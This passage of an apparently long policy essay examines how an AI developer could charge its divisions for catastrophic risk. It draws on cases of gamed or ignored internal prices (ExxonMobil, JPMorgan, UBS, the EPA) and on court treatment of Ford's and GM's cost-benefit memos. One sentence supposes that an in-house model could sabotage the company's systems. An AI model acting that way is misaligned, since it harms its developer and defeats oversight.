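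A fee on risk would therefore be based on an estimate, and a division could lower its bill by changing the estimate without making anything safer. Trading risk would be even harder. BP's units could exchange permits one for one because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever refinery emits it. If a biology team sold a 1-in-a-million risk to a cybersecurity team, the company would be relying on both teams' estimates being wrong by the same factor.

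Carbon charges have another advantage because using less energy saves money. Managers at Yale who stopped heating empty rooms also lowered the university's fuel bill, and BP's cuts left it with more gas to sell. Some safety work also pays for itself, such as security that keeps thieves from stealing a model. But a filter against biological weapons mostly costs money and annoys some customers. A risk charge at an AI developer would therefore probably have less effect than a carbon price of similar size.

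An AI developer could still copy Yale's method. If it had 40 internal projects, it could randomly choose 20 to pay a risk charge from their budgets and only tell the managers of the other 20 what their charge would have been. After a year, it could compare how much each group spent on safeguards, how quickly they fixed known weaknesses and how often they changed a launch. The comparison would show whether managers respond more to a real fee than to a reported one, but it wouldn't measure catastrophic risk.

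The company could also charge for things it can count, such as each use of a model without its safety filters. At one cent each, the 133 million contractor exchanges that Anthropic ran without its bioweapon filters would have cost $1.33 million, enough for a budget manager to ask why. The count would have to come from a system that keeps running when the filters are off.

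## How internal prices are gamed or ignored

Lowering a risk estimate is usually easier than making a product safer, and executives can also accept an honest estimate and then ignore it. Critics and investigators have examined how an oil company, two banks and a government agency priced or measured harm, and an AI developer's risk charge could fail in the same ways.

### Two carbon costs at ExxonMobil

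In its 2013 annual forecast of energy demand, ExxonMobil assumed that climate policies in rich countries would cost about $60 per ton of carbon dioxide by 2030 and about $80 by 2040. The company called this a "proxy cost" and told investors that it was integral to planning. In 2018 New York State sued, accusing ExxonMobil of misleading investors by using much lower costs in private.

The New York Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Pretrial Memorandum* (2019) alleges that ExxonMobil's internal planning guide had for years given a carbon cost of at most $40 a ton in rich countries and told staff to leave carbon costs out of their main projections everywhere else. It also alleges that in May 2014 Guy Powell, the company's greenhouse gas manager, warned senior executives that recent reports had "implied" that the company used its public carbon cost figures to evaluate investments.

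Powell also pointed out that a low carbon cost is cautious for some decisions and risky for others. It makes a project that cuts emissions look less valuable, so the company won't overspend on it. But it also makes a project that adds emissions look better than it is.

ExxonMobil raised the figures for rich countries a month later. When planners applied them to the oil sands in Alberta, which take a great deal of energy to turn into crude oil, one supervisor reported "massive GHG costs". Management told the planners to use Alberta's existing rules instead. For the Kearl project, this meant $24 a ton on only 15–20% of emissions, with no increase until 2065. At 20%, the effective cost is

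$24 × 0.20 = $4.80 a ton

A project emitting a million tons a year would therefore show a carbon cost of $4.8 million in 2040 instead of $80 million. The state alleged that ExxonMobil used a carbon cost of zero when it approved more than $800 million for a chemical plant expansion in Texas.

ExxonMobil replied that it used the two costs for different purposes. The $80 went into its forecast of oil demand. Climate policies would reduce demand and so lower the price of oil, on which every project's expected revenue depended. The lower figures covered only what a particular project would pay for its own emissions, and planners were supposed to use local rules instead when they knew them. Alberta did tax only part of each project's emissions.

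After a twelve-day trial in *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, the judge ruled for ExxonMobil, finding that the state had not proved that the company misled investors about anything important to them (Ostrager, 2019). He believed every ExxonMobil witness and thought that no reasonable investor would rely on guesses about costs 20 or 30 years away. Massachusetts, which had its own case against ExxonMobil, later argued that this test was too narrow because the judge had considered only decisions to buy or sell shares, although investors make other decisions too (Commonwealth of Massachusetts, 2020).

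The ruling was about what ExxonMobil told its investors, so it did not settle whether $5 was a sensible price for planning. The company's defence is reasonable if the price is a forecast of its own costs, though its assumption that Alberta's rules would stay unchanged for 50 years is hard to reconcile with its public forecast of rising costs. The defence is weaker if the price is meant to steer investment. A fall in the oil price lowers the value of clean and dirty barrels by the same amount, and only the cost per ton of emissions makes the dirty barrel less attractive. According to the state, ExxonMobil's own analysis found that its Alberta method had cut the emissions cost from $4 a barrel to $0.25.

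An AI developer could likewise have two prices. Its safety policy might value a death at $14.2 million while its product divisions planned launches using $2.5 million. For a release that adds 10 expected deaths, using the lower price would cut the charge from $142 million to $25 million, and a month's delay costing $100 million would no longer look worthwhile. The company could also publish its absolute risk but base its decisions on marginal risk.

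Ostrager noted that if ExxonMobil's projections proved too low, the real costs would eventually appear in its accounts. A risk charge that is too low would not be corrected this way, because most of the harm it covers would fall on people whose losses never enter the company's books.

### A new risk model at JPMorgan

Banks limit how much risk their traders may take, and traders who reach the limit have a good reason to question how the bank measures risk. The usual measure is value-at-risk. If a portfolio's daily value-at-risk is $100 million at the 95% level, the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on one trading day in 20.

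In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out, was building up very large bets on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. A US Senate subcommittee investigation found that the office had pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit for several days. The bank temporarily raised the limit. At the end of the month, the office adopted a new model, which cut its measured value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million overnight.

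The traders then roughly tripled their positions by the end of March. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion on them that year.

Part of the fall in measured risk came from an arithmetic error. A spreadsheet was supposed to calculate how much a rate had moved by dividing the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 4 to 6, the change is 2 and the average is 5, so the result should be 40%. Dividing by the sum, 10, gives 20%. The error therefore halved the volatility fed into the model.

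According to the trade magazine CFO, JPMorgan's own review found that the bank had never automated the model's calculations and that staff ran them on "error prone" spreadsheets. The office's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built the positions. Its risk committee met infrequently, and some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office.

The people who built and approved the model seem to have believed it was more accurate than the old one, which some of them thought overstated the risk. This makes the case more worrying for an AI developer, because hiring honest people isn't enough to prevent the problem. A team that has exceeded its limit will search hard for reasons why the measurement is too high. It has much less incentive to look for mistakes that make it too low, and a mistake that halves the measured risk will look like the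 improvement the team was hoping for.

In the example of the month's delay, halving the estimated risk would change the decision from waiting to releasing. Suppose that a week before launch, the product team finds a new method for converting test scores into the chance of a real attack, and the new method gives half the old figure. It may be better, but nobody will know by launch, and the team would probably not have looked for it if the old method had given a low number.

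### Cheap funding at UBS

A price can also fail by leaving out the risk that matters. The Swiss bank UBS wrote down its American mortgage investments and related holdings by $18.7 billion in 2007 and reported write-downs of about $19 billion more in the first quarter of 2008, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

At a large bank, trading desks borrow from the bank's own treasury to buy securities. The interest is an internal fee that comes out of the desk's profits. UBS could borrow cheaply because lenders considered it very safe, and it passed these low rates on to its desks. In its April 2008 report to shareholders, the bank acknowledged that its funding system had contributed to the build-up of mortgage investments. UBS had not properly adjusted the rates for the difference between securities that a desk could sell in an hour and complicated ones that it might be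 unable to sell at all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a desk borrows $10 billion from its bank's treasury at 5.2% to buy mortgage securities paying 5.5%. It earns $30 million a year, and it has an incentive to make the trade as large as it can. If the treasury charged 5.6% because the securities would be hard to sell in a crisis, the same trade would lose $10 million a year and the desk would have no reason to make it.

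UBS's risk measurements had a similar gap. On some of its positions, the bank bought protection against only the first 2–4% of losses. This seemed enough based on past price movements, so the bank's risk systems treated the positions as fully hedged. If a $10 billion position with 3% protection falls by 30%, it loses $3 billion and the protection pays $300 million.

There were other causes too. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) attributed the losses mainly to organisational weaknesses and poor risk assessment, combined with exceptional markets. Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs* notes that UBS's own lawyers and auditors prepared the report behind the internal account, with help from outside firms. The account therefore deserves some caution, although the bank had little reason to invent a flaw in its own funding system.

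An AI developer would create the same gap if it charged its divisions for public releases but not for using models inside the company. A division could avoid the charge by keeping a dangerous model in-house and letting it run experiments or write code with few restrictions. Outsiders couldn't misuse the model directly, but someone could steal it, and the model could sabotage the company's systems. Charging every research team the same internal rate for chips would also leave a gap, because a team would pay no more to make models better at virology than to make them better at spelling.

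Charging for only part of the risk can be worse than not charging at all if it pushes work towards risks the charge doesn't cover. The company would need to check where work moves after the charge begins.

### Health benefits the EPA stopped pricing

The US Environmental Protection Agency used to put a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that its air pollution rules prevented. On January 12, 2026, alongside a rule for gas turbines, it announced that it would stop doing this for fine particles and ozone, though it still calculates what its rules cost industry. Long-term exposure to these pollutants is linked to asthma, heart and lung disease, and early death, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026).

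The EPA said it had declined to put a dollar value on health effects because its earlier methods had often given the public "false precision and confidence". It said it would still consider those effects.

The complaint about precision has some merit. Reporting a benefit of $4.37 billion is misleading when the true figure could be anywhere between $1 billion and $15 billion, but the analyst can fix this by reporting the range. Removing the benefit leaves a table with a dollar figure for the cost and a blank for the benefit, and a reader adding up the table will treat the blank as zero. Zero is also a precise estimate, and the evidence that these pollutants kill people rules it out.

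Uncertainty about the exact benefit often doesn't affect the decision. When the EPA tightened its limit on fine particles in 2024, it estimated up to $77 of health benefits in 2032 for every dollar of cost. If that estimate were ten times too high, the limit would still bring $7.70 of benefits per dollar. Someone who wanted to reject the limit on cost grounds would have to argue that the estimate was more than 77 times too high, not just imprecise.

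The costs are also uncertain, because companies may find cheaper ways to comply than the agency expects, or discover that a new filter doesn't work in their plant. An agency that drops every uncertain number should therefore drop its cost estimates too.

This failure is the easiest for AI developers to repeat, because their probability estimates really are poor. In the earlier chain of estimates for a biological attack, the charge could reasonably have been anything from about $16 million to $1.3 billion. A cautious lawyer might call that range meaningless and recommend cutting it from the memo. The executives would then see a $100 million cost for the delay and the words "catastrophic risk: low". Fear of lawsuits could also lead the company to remove the range.

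A better rule would treat costs and benefits the same way. If the memo can't include a range for the risk, it should not include a single figure for lost sales, which may depend on equally doubtful guesses about customers and competitors. Alternatively, the memo could give the break-even risk, about 7 in a million for this delay, and each executive could write down whether they think the true risk is higher.

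### A price that never changes a decision

A company can calculate its price honestly and include every risk, and the price may still have no effect on its decisions. Companies have used internal carbon prices for decades, but there is little systematic evidence on how often these prices change an investment decision.

In the ExxonMobil trial, Peter Boukouzis, an expert witness for New York, replaced the carbon costs in 27 of the company's internal economic models with the higher public ones. The projects became less profitable, but Ostrager found that Boukouzis had not shown that any would become unprofitable. The average return was still 12.7% a year. An expert for ExxonMobil concluded that the higher cost would not have reversed any decision about whether a project was viable.

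This is weak evidence about carbon prices in general. All but three of the models covered Alberta, at least 19 were not used for investment decisions, and Boukouzis admitted not understanding how some of them worked. The judge gave the testimony no weight. Still, the result is plausible, because an oil project expected to earn billions can absorb a large carbon cost, just as an AI model expected to earn billions can absorb a $142 million charge.

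The result also seems to conflict with the state's other evidence. ExxonMobil's staff had warned that the public carbon cost would cause "large write-downs" in Alberta and shorten the life of the Cold Lake oil field. The result and the warning could both be true, because a field can be well worth opening but not worth running for as long as the company planned.

Suppose a field earns $300 million in its first year and $20 million less each year after that. Without a carbon cost, the company runs it for 15 years and earns $2.4 billion. A carbon cost of $60 million a year would make the field unprofitable after 12 years, but the company would still earn $1.56 billion. The carbon cost therefore doesn't change the decision to open the field, but it prevents three years of emissions if executives also use it to decide when to close.

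An AI developer should similarly apply its charge when deciding how long to delay a release, how strong to make a filter and how many customers to give early access. A charge far too small to justify cancelling a release may still justify another two weeks of testing.

The company could also record, for each decision, what it would have done without the charge and what it did with it. If the charge reversed none of the last hundred decisions, the price may be too low, or executives may be ignoring it. More encouragingly, staff may know about the charge and have stopped proposing things that would fail because of it. To tell these explanations apart, the company would need to look at early drafts and abandoned proposals as well as the final memos.

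### Why low estimates survive

The person who knows most about a project usually wants it to go ahead. A product manager, for example, has the test results, understands the safeguards and will receive a bonus if the model launches on time. Asking the manager to estimate the risk saves effort, but a high estimate could waste a year of the manager's work.

UBS admitted in its report to shareholders that employees had "insufficient incentives to protect the UBS franchise long-term", according to Lanka Business Online. UBS paid traders bonuses based on each year's revenue, before anyone could know whether the investments would hold their value. A trader could have collected four good bonuses on securities that paid a little extra every year and then collapsed in the fifth.

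A bank can usually check its everyday risk estimates quickly. If a model's value-at-risk estimate is half the true figure, and daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses will exceed the estimate on about 51 trading days a year instead of the expected 12 or 13. A manager who looked would notice within a few months.

A low estimate of catastrophic risk could last for an entire career, because a decade without a catastrophe is almost certain whether the annual probability is 3 in a million or 3 in 100,000. After such a decade, the team that gave the lower figure seems to have been right, and a colleague who gave the higher one seems to have delayed a good product for no reason. Promotions would gradually favour the people with the lowest estimates, even if none of them lied.

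Honest mistakes bias approvals in the same direction. Suppose ten teams each want to release a product worth $100 million that has a true risk charge of $142 million. The company should reject all ten. But the teams can't measure the risk exactly, so five estimate a third of the true charge ($47 million) and five estimate three times the true charge ($426 million). The company will approve the five products whose risk was underestimated.

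The charges on approved projects would then add up to $237 million, when the true total is $710 million. To correct for this, the company could raise all its estimates before comparing them with profits, or use a disproportion factor, as British safety regulators do. A factor of three would be enough to reject all ten products here, but it would also stop some safe products whose risk the teams had overestimated.

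### Separating the estimator from the project

The obvious remedy is to have someone else make the estimate, which JPMorgan and UBS had both done on paper. JPMorgan had risk managers and a group that reviewed new models, but some of the risk managers did not feel free to object. Lanka Business Online reports that UBS's market risk control team did not sufficiently "challenge" the desk dealing in mortgage-backed investments, even as the desk's holdings grew. A separate team makes little difference if the people it checks control its pay or can overrule it without explanation.

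The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law required some factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when actual pollution was well above it. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

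These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one mattered. But it suggests that who chooses and pays the estimator matters a great deal, and a company can change that quickly.

An AI developer could assign its risk analysts to projects at random and pay them from a central budget that no product division controls. It could also have two groups independently estimate the catastrophic risk of the same release. If one group says 1 in 100,000 and the other says 1 in a million, the executives would at least know that the number depends on who produced it. The company should decide in advance how to resolve such a disagreement, for instance by using the higher estimate, because otherwise the product division will quote the lower one.

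Repeating the measurement is much harder for an AI company. The engineers in Gujarat could climb the same chimney and take another reading, but the company can check only the observable parts of its estimate.

### Forecasts, frozen inputs and overrides

One way to do this is to make analysts record forecasts about common events that the larger estimate depends on. Before a release, they might predict how many testers will get past the filters in the first month, or whether the security team will find a serious flaw. Each forecast needs a date and a clear way to tell whether it came true.

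Suppose a team records 40 such forecasts in a year and gives each unwelcome event a 5% chance. About two should happen. If eight happen, and the events are unrelated, an accurate team would have had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a result at least this bad. The company would have good evidence that the team is too optimistic, and could raise its estimates of rare events too. A team could still predict jailbreaks well and be badly wrong about terrorism, so a good record deserves only limited trust.

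Freezing the inputs would help with the JPMorgan problem. The company would set its value per death, its model and its list of risks before a team starts preparing a release, and any change would apply only to later releases. If analysts find a serious mistake halfway through, they could report the results from both versions. At JPMorgan, this would have put the $132 million and $66 million estimates side by side, and somebody might have asked why the estimated risk had halved overnight.

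Frozen inputs can also go out of date, as happened when the American nuclear regulator kept its radiation price at $2,000 for two decades. ExxonMobil reasonably argued in court that planners should replace a default figure if they knew more about local conditions. A company can allow this and still prevent most of the abuse by recording every change and requiring evidence for it, whether it raises or lowers the figure. If 30 teams have changed the default risk and 29 of them have lowered it, the company should suspect that some of the changes were not honest corrections.

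Executives will sometimes want to release a model even though the charge implies they should wait. They may have good reasons, such as information the analysts lacked, and a company that never allowed this would be trusting a rough estimate too much. But the executive should have to sign a statement giving the charge, the expected profit and the reason for going ahead.

Recording a risk won't change much by itself. The Senate subcommittee found that JPMorgan's investment office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The bank's systems recorded the breaches, and the trading continued. In February, a different risk measure showed that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. One of the office's senior risk managers dismissed the figure as "garbage", but it was close to what the portfolio eventually lost.

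The statement has to reach somebody who didn't want the release and has the power to stop it. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust already vote when a decision relies heavily on marginal risk, and the company could extend that rule to every override. It could also publish the number and total charge of overrides each year without revealing any product plans. Thirty overrides totaling $10 billion would worry people far more than three totaling $50 million, and would be hard to explain.

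## How courts treat companies that price deaths

A signed record of every override would be useful to a company's board and to anyone suing the company. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, lawyers suing American carmakers used the companies' own comparisons of repair costs and human lives in court.

### Ford's memo and the Pinto

The most famous comparison comes from a 1973 Ford memo about fires caused by leaking fuel. Mother Jones published the figures in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977).

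| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Total benefit | | | $49.5 million |
| Cars and light trucks modified | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The cost was almost three times the benefit, so the modification failed the test.

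According to a 1991 investigation by the law professor Gary Schwartz, summarised by the trade publication WardsAuto, Ford's analysts wrote the memo containing this table for federal regulators who were considering a new safety standard. The memo was about American vehicles in general, and about cars that roll over, whereas the Pinto was notorious for catching fire when hit from behind. It did not discuss the cost of lawsuits. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group that is very critical of Ford, also describes the analysis as an argument against the standard. The popular story that Ford used the table to decide that paying the families of dead Pinto owners would be cheaper than fixing the car's fuel tank is therefore mostly wrong.

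Accounts differ on where Ford got its $200,000 value for a life. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) traces it to typical court compensation for a death. According to Schwartz, Ford put a value on life because the regulators did. Schwartz's account seems more likely, since the document was addressed to the regulators.

The value per death was much too low in either case. With the other values unchanged, the modification would have paid for itself at about $690,000 per death. Viscusi used $3 million in the 1982 dispute over workplace hazards, which is roughly $1.4 million in 1973 prices, so an analyst using his figure would have recommended the modification.

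### What the Pinto jury heard

In May 1972, a new Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, needed years of surgery. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. According to the Center for Auto Safety, the jurors chose $125 million because Ford had made $124 million in profit on the Pinto. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced amount in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

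Viscusi writes that Grimshaw's side used the memo to portray Ford as callous. But the appeals court relied on other evidence to explain what Ford's managers had known and decided. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture at 21 miles per hour. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive, testified that senior managers knew this and went ahead to save money. A report from April 1971 had recommended saving $20.9 million by waiting two years to add tank protection that would cost $4 to $8 a car.

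That report was about money and did not put a value on anyone's life. The court still condemned Ford for a "cost-benefit analysis balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". A company that never priced a death can therefore face this accusation if its documents show that it knew about a danger and the cost of fixing it.

Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, dispute the court's picture of a deliberate choice. Drawing on original documents and interviews, they argue that nobody at Ford made a "decision" to sell an unsafe car, and that the Pinto was the routine product of separate departments doing their jobs. The appeals court had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Grimshaw, so its account is not a neutral history. But the two accounts are partly compatible, since a company can arrive at a dangerous car through a series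 of small postponements.

### General Motors' $2.20 a car

Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors (GM), wrote a similar memo in 1973. He valued each death in a fuel-fed fire at $200,000 and calculated that preventing all such fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. He added that a human death was "really beyond value, subjectively".

The memo became important in a 1999 trial in California. A speeding drunk driver had hit a Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and the fire severely burned the six people inside. Their lawyers argued that GM could have prevented this by moving the fuel tank, at a cost of $8.59 a car. That is about four times Ivey's $2.20, so the change wasn't worth its cost by GM's own figures. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." The judge later cut the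 punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

Viscusi objects that the numbers were too small. Ivey's figure implies about 55 deaths for every 5 million new cars. At $7 million per death, a typical estimate around the time of the trial, preventing them would be worth $77 a car. The cost of moving the tank is in prices from an earlier decade, but converting the $7 million to 1973 prices still gives about $20 a car, more than twice that cost.

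A better value of life might not have helped GM with the jury, because a trial begins after somebody has been hurt. In Ford's table, preventing one death would have meant modifying about 69,000 vehicles, at a cost of roughly $760,000, because nobody knew in advance which vehicle would burn. By the time of a trial, the jury knows who was hurt and compares one dead or injured person with an $11 part. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, wrote that the victim appears in court as "a person, not a probability", while the people a design has protected are invisible.

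### The experiment with mock jurors

Viscusi tested whether better analysis would protect a company. He gave 489 jury-eligible people a written case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. The manufacturer had chosen not to spend $40 million to prevent ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life. A court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since changed the design. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages and decided whether to award any, and how much.

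Each participant read only one version of the case. A follow-up study with 206 more people added two further versions.

| What the company had done | Share awarding punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a death at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a death at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer, which the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
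| Analysis, with examples of the safety features it had led to | 76% | $1 million |

The US car safety regulator valued a life at $3 million at the time. A company that followed the government's method was right to refuse a repair costing $4 million per life saved, yet the median award against it was ten times the median award against a company that had not analysed the risk.

It is less clear whether analysis also made people more likely to punish the company. Viscusi wrote that it did in the discussion paper on the experiment, *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000). In the published article he made the weaker claim that sound analysis did not make punishment less likely, which fits the reported shares better.

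The most encouraging result is in the last row, where participants learned that the company's earlier analyses had led to stronger doors and stability controls, and that it had spent the money on other changes that might save more lives at less cost. Fewer of them awarded punitive damages and the median award fell back to $1 million, but three-quarters still wanted to punish the company.

The participants read a short summary individually, without hearing witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, so the dollar amounts are a poor forecast of real verdicts. The experiment is better evidence about the direction of the effect.

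### Why a higher value could raise the award

Viscusi attributes the $10 million to anchoring, the tendency to choose a number by starting from one just seen. Jurors who want to send the company a message need a figure that will get its attention, and if the company already values a death at $3 million, an award of $1 million looks too small to change anything. In the versions where the company valued a death at $800,000 and at $3 million, the median award was roughly three to four times that value, which is consistent with people starting from it and going up. The award was much lower in the version with examples of past safety features, so a favourable account of the analysis may weaken the effect.

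The awards don't make much sense as a calculated deterrent. To make a $4 million repair worth buying, the courts would need to charge the company $4 million for each death. Compensation already came to $800,000, so punitive damages of $3.2 million would have been enough, assuming that every death led to a successful lawsuit. That amount does not depend on the value the company used in its analysis.

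In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, Robert MacCoun, who studies juries, accepted Viscusi's results for the sake of argument but disputed the claim that they reflected hindsight bias. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how likely an event had seemed beforehand, after learning that it happened. All of Viscusi's participants knew about the accident, so hindsight alone can't explain why some groups punished the company more than others. Viscusi also had no evidence that participants who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely.

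MacCoun suggested that some of the difference might come from a clash of values. Many people think it is wrong to let somebody die in order to save money, and a written analysis proves that the company considered doing exactly that. On this view the jurors understood the case perfectly well and disapproved. (MacCoun's own summary of the Pinto case repeats the popular story that Ford rejected an $11 repair to the car because of the memo, which shows how far the story had spread.)

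If jurors are making a mistake, clearer instructions or an expert witness might correct it. But if they object to weighing lives against money at all, a rule that hides the analysis from them would replace their moral judgement with an economist's. The evidence is mixed. The version with examples of past safety improvements softened people's reactions, so explanation can reduce some of the hostility. But Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, also gave mock jurors model instructions for setting economically efficient awards, and they were unwilling or unable to follow them.

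Letting judges decide might not help much either. MacCoun cites two studies in which professional judges also showed hindsight bias, and notes that groups tend to be somewhat less prone to it than individuals.

### Did the verdicts stop carmakers from analysing risk?

Viscusi argues that these cases led carmakers to stop writing such analyses. His main example is a faulty ignition switch that GM used in several small cars. The switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the power and could stop the airbags from inflating. In 2007 GM estimated that a recall would cost $100 million. It did not begin one until 2014, after at least 13 deaths.

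The recall would have passed an ordinary cost-benefit test. The Department of Transportation then used a figure of $9.1 million per death, which puts 13 deaths at $118 million, excluding injuries. By January 2015, the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims, which raises the total to $455 million. Viscusi acknowledges that this calculation uses hindsight, because nobody outside GM knows how many deaths the company expected in 2007.

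He found no sign in the public record that GM had estimated this. The company knew what a recall would cost but apparently had nothing to compare that cost with. GM's 315-page internal investigation does not mention any study of the switch's safety. Staff had classified the fault as a matter of customer "convenience". A company memo told employees to avoid terms such as "defect", "dangerous", "safety", "deathtrap" and "you're toast". In meetings, people gave what they called the GM nod, agreeing that something should be done while understanding that nobody would do it.

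The evidence that earlier verdicts caused GM's safety culture is weak. In a 2015 speech to other economists, Viscusi presented the culture as a consequence of the verdicts, but in his longer law article he calls this a reasonable hypothesis and admits that the causal link "is not known". The list of forbidden words shows that GM worried about how outsiders would read its documents. But Viscusi has no testimony from managers who stopped an analysis because of a verdict, and no comparison with carmakers that had not faced such verdicts. GM's thin profit margins on these cars could also explain the culture, and a large bureaucracy can ignore bad news even without fear of lawsuits.

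Staying silent did not protect companies much either. GM still had to pay the maximum fine of $35 million for failing to report the defect, set up the compensation fund and recall the cars. In the experiment, 85% of people wanted to punish a company that had done no analysis.

### Viscusi's safe harbour

Viscusi proposes that companies use the government's value of a statistical life and that the law protect them when they do. This protection, called a safe harbour, would cover analyses that follow federal agencies' methods. If an analysis showed that a safety feature cost more than it was worth, the company could use the analysis in its defence, but plaintiffs could not introduce it themselves. If the analysis showed that the feature was worth its cost and the company left it out anyway, the analysis would not be protected. In a stronger version, companies would file their analyses with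 the Department of Transportation, which could review and approve them.

The main weakness is that the company itself estimates the risk. In the release example, the developer would have no protection if it released the model despite the $142 million charge. If its analysts halved their estimate of the risk, the charge would fall below the cost of waiting and the same release would be protected. A team would then have a legal as well as a commercial reason to prefer the lower estimate. Agency review would help only if the agency could tell a good estimate from a bad one.

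Keeping documents from juries can also make punitive damages harder to win. The court in Grimshaw's case argued that these damages were the most effective remedy because safety standards and criminal law had failed to protect consumers from defective products. Lawyers had to find Ford's internal reports to prove what its managers knew. Viscusi's rule would still allow crash tests as evidence, but a company might try to put as much as possible into the protected analysis.

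Viscusi also bases his case on products whose buyers get the benefits. A driver who pays for a safer car is less likely to die in it, so a company that weighs price against safety is making roughly the choice the buyer would make. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not have been choosing between a cheaper model and a safer one. A safe harbour for AI developers would therefore protect companies that imposed risks on strangers, and it would have to be justified by better decisions overall.

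### A risk charge as evidence

Suppose the lower estimate is honest, and releasing now adds 5 in a million to the probability of the million-death attack. The $71 million charge is less than the $100 million cost of waiting, so the company releases the model. In court, a lawyer could describe the analysts' memo as proof that executives expected five deaths and accepted them to save $100 million.

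The company would have a defence that Ford lacked. With 12.5 million vehicles on the road, Ford's analysts could be almost certain that people would burn to death. The AI developer's five expected deaths are an average of a very unlikely disaster and a much likelier outcome in which nobody dies. This could matter legally, because the court in Grimshaw's case agreed that punitive damages should require conscious disregard of the probability of injury, not just a possibility. But the defence would be hard to explain to a jury after the disaster had happened. The memo should state the probability alongside the expected deaths, so that nobody can quote the deaths without it.

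If the attack killed a million people, the memo would hardly affect what the company paid, because compensation alone would bankrupt it. The memo would matter far more after a smaller accident that killed 20 or 50 people, when the company still had plenty of money to lose. It could also come up in a lawsuit about something else. Ford's memo was about rollovers, but people have cited it against the company for decades in arguments about rear-end crashes.

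Published statements carry some of the same danger. After an accident, people suing Anthropic could cite its February 2026 conclusion that its work passes a societal cost-benefit test as evidence that it knew of the risk and went ahead. If the company used words like "very low" instead of a dollar figure, jurors would have no number to anchor on, but they could still see that it knew of the risk.

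Plaintiffs would still have other evidence against an AI developer that set no price on deaths, such as test results showing how often people get past its safeguards and messages from employees who wanted more time. Crash tests and a former executive's testimony were enough to sustain a finding of malice against Ford. A price adds to the legal danger mainly when the company refuses a safeguard, and a higher price leads to fewer refusals. At $14.2 million per death, the manufacturer in Viscusi's experiment would have made the $4 million repair, which might have prevented the accident and the lawsuit.

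Based on the version of the experiment in which people were most lenient, a developer could also record the safeguards it bought and the releases it postponed because of the charge, so that a jury hears about those decisions as well as the one in court. Records of overrides would still be the most dangerous documents, because they show executives rejecting their own company's analysis. Viscusi's safe harbour would exclude them, probably rightly.

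Company lawyers may suggest that all work on shadow prices go through them to keep it confidential. In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally protects legal advice but not ordinary business analysis, so a court might still order the company to disclose the work. Sending it through lawyers would also keep the estimates from many of the engineers who could correct them.

British safety law gives companies a much better reason to write the analysis down. An employer must prove that a missing precaution was not reasonably practicable, which is hard to do without a record of weighing the risk against the cost. The comparison is imperfect, because British judges usually decide injury claims without a jury and rarely award punitive damages. But it suggests that the American carmakers' problem came partly from a legal system in which an honest analysis could leave a company worse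 off in court than no analysis.

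## How outsiders could make the price count

If a developer waits a month because it would charge itself $142 million for an early release, its competitors can take the sales it loses. Everyone benefits from the added safety, including those competitors. Anthropic warned investors that delaying or restricting a release for more testing could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

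Developers have a selfish reason to care about each other's safety. Ortutay reports that Anthropic told investors its business could be hurt by a serious incident at another developer. But each developer would prefer the others to pay for preventing such incidents. A charge imposed on all of them from outside would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful.

### Why a bigger catastrophe may not slow a race

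*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race between two developers to launch artificial general intelligence, AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. The first to launch wins almost the whole prize, but if the system turns out to be unsafe, the catastrophe hurts both developers equally.

Let V be the value of the prize, π the probability that the system is safe, D the loss that a catastrophe would cause each developer, and I the cost of launching. If second place is worth nothing, a developer's expected payoffs are

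Launch first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Let the rival launch: −(1 − π)D

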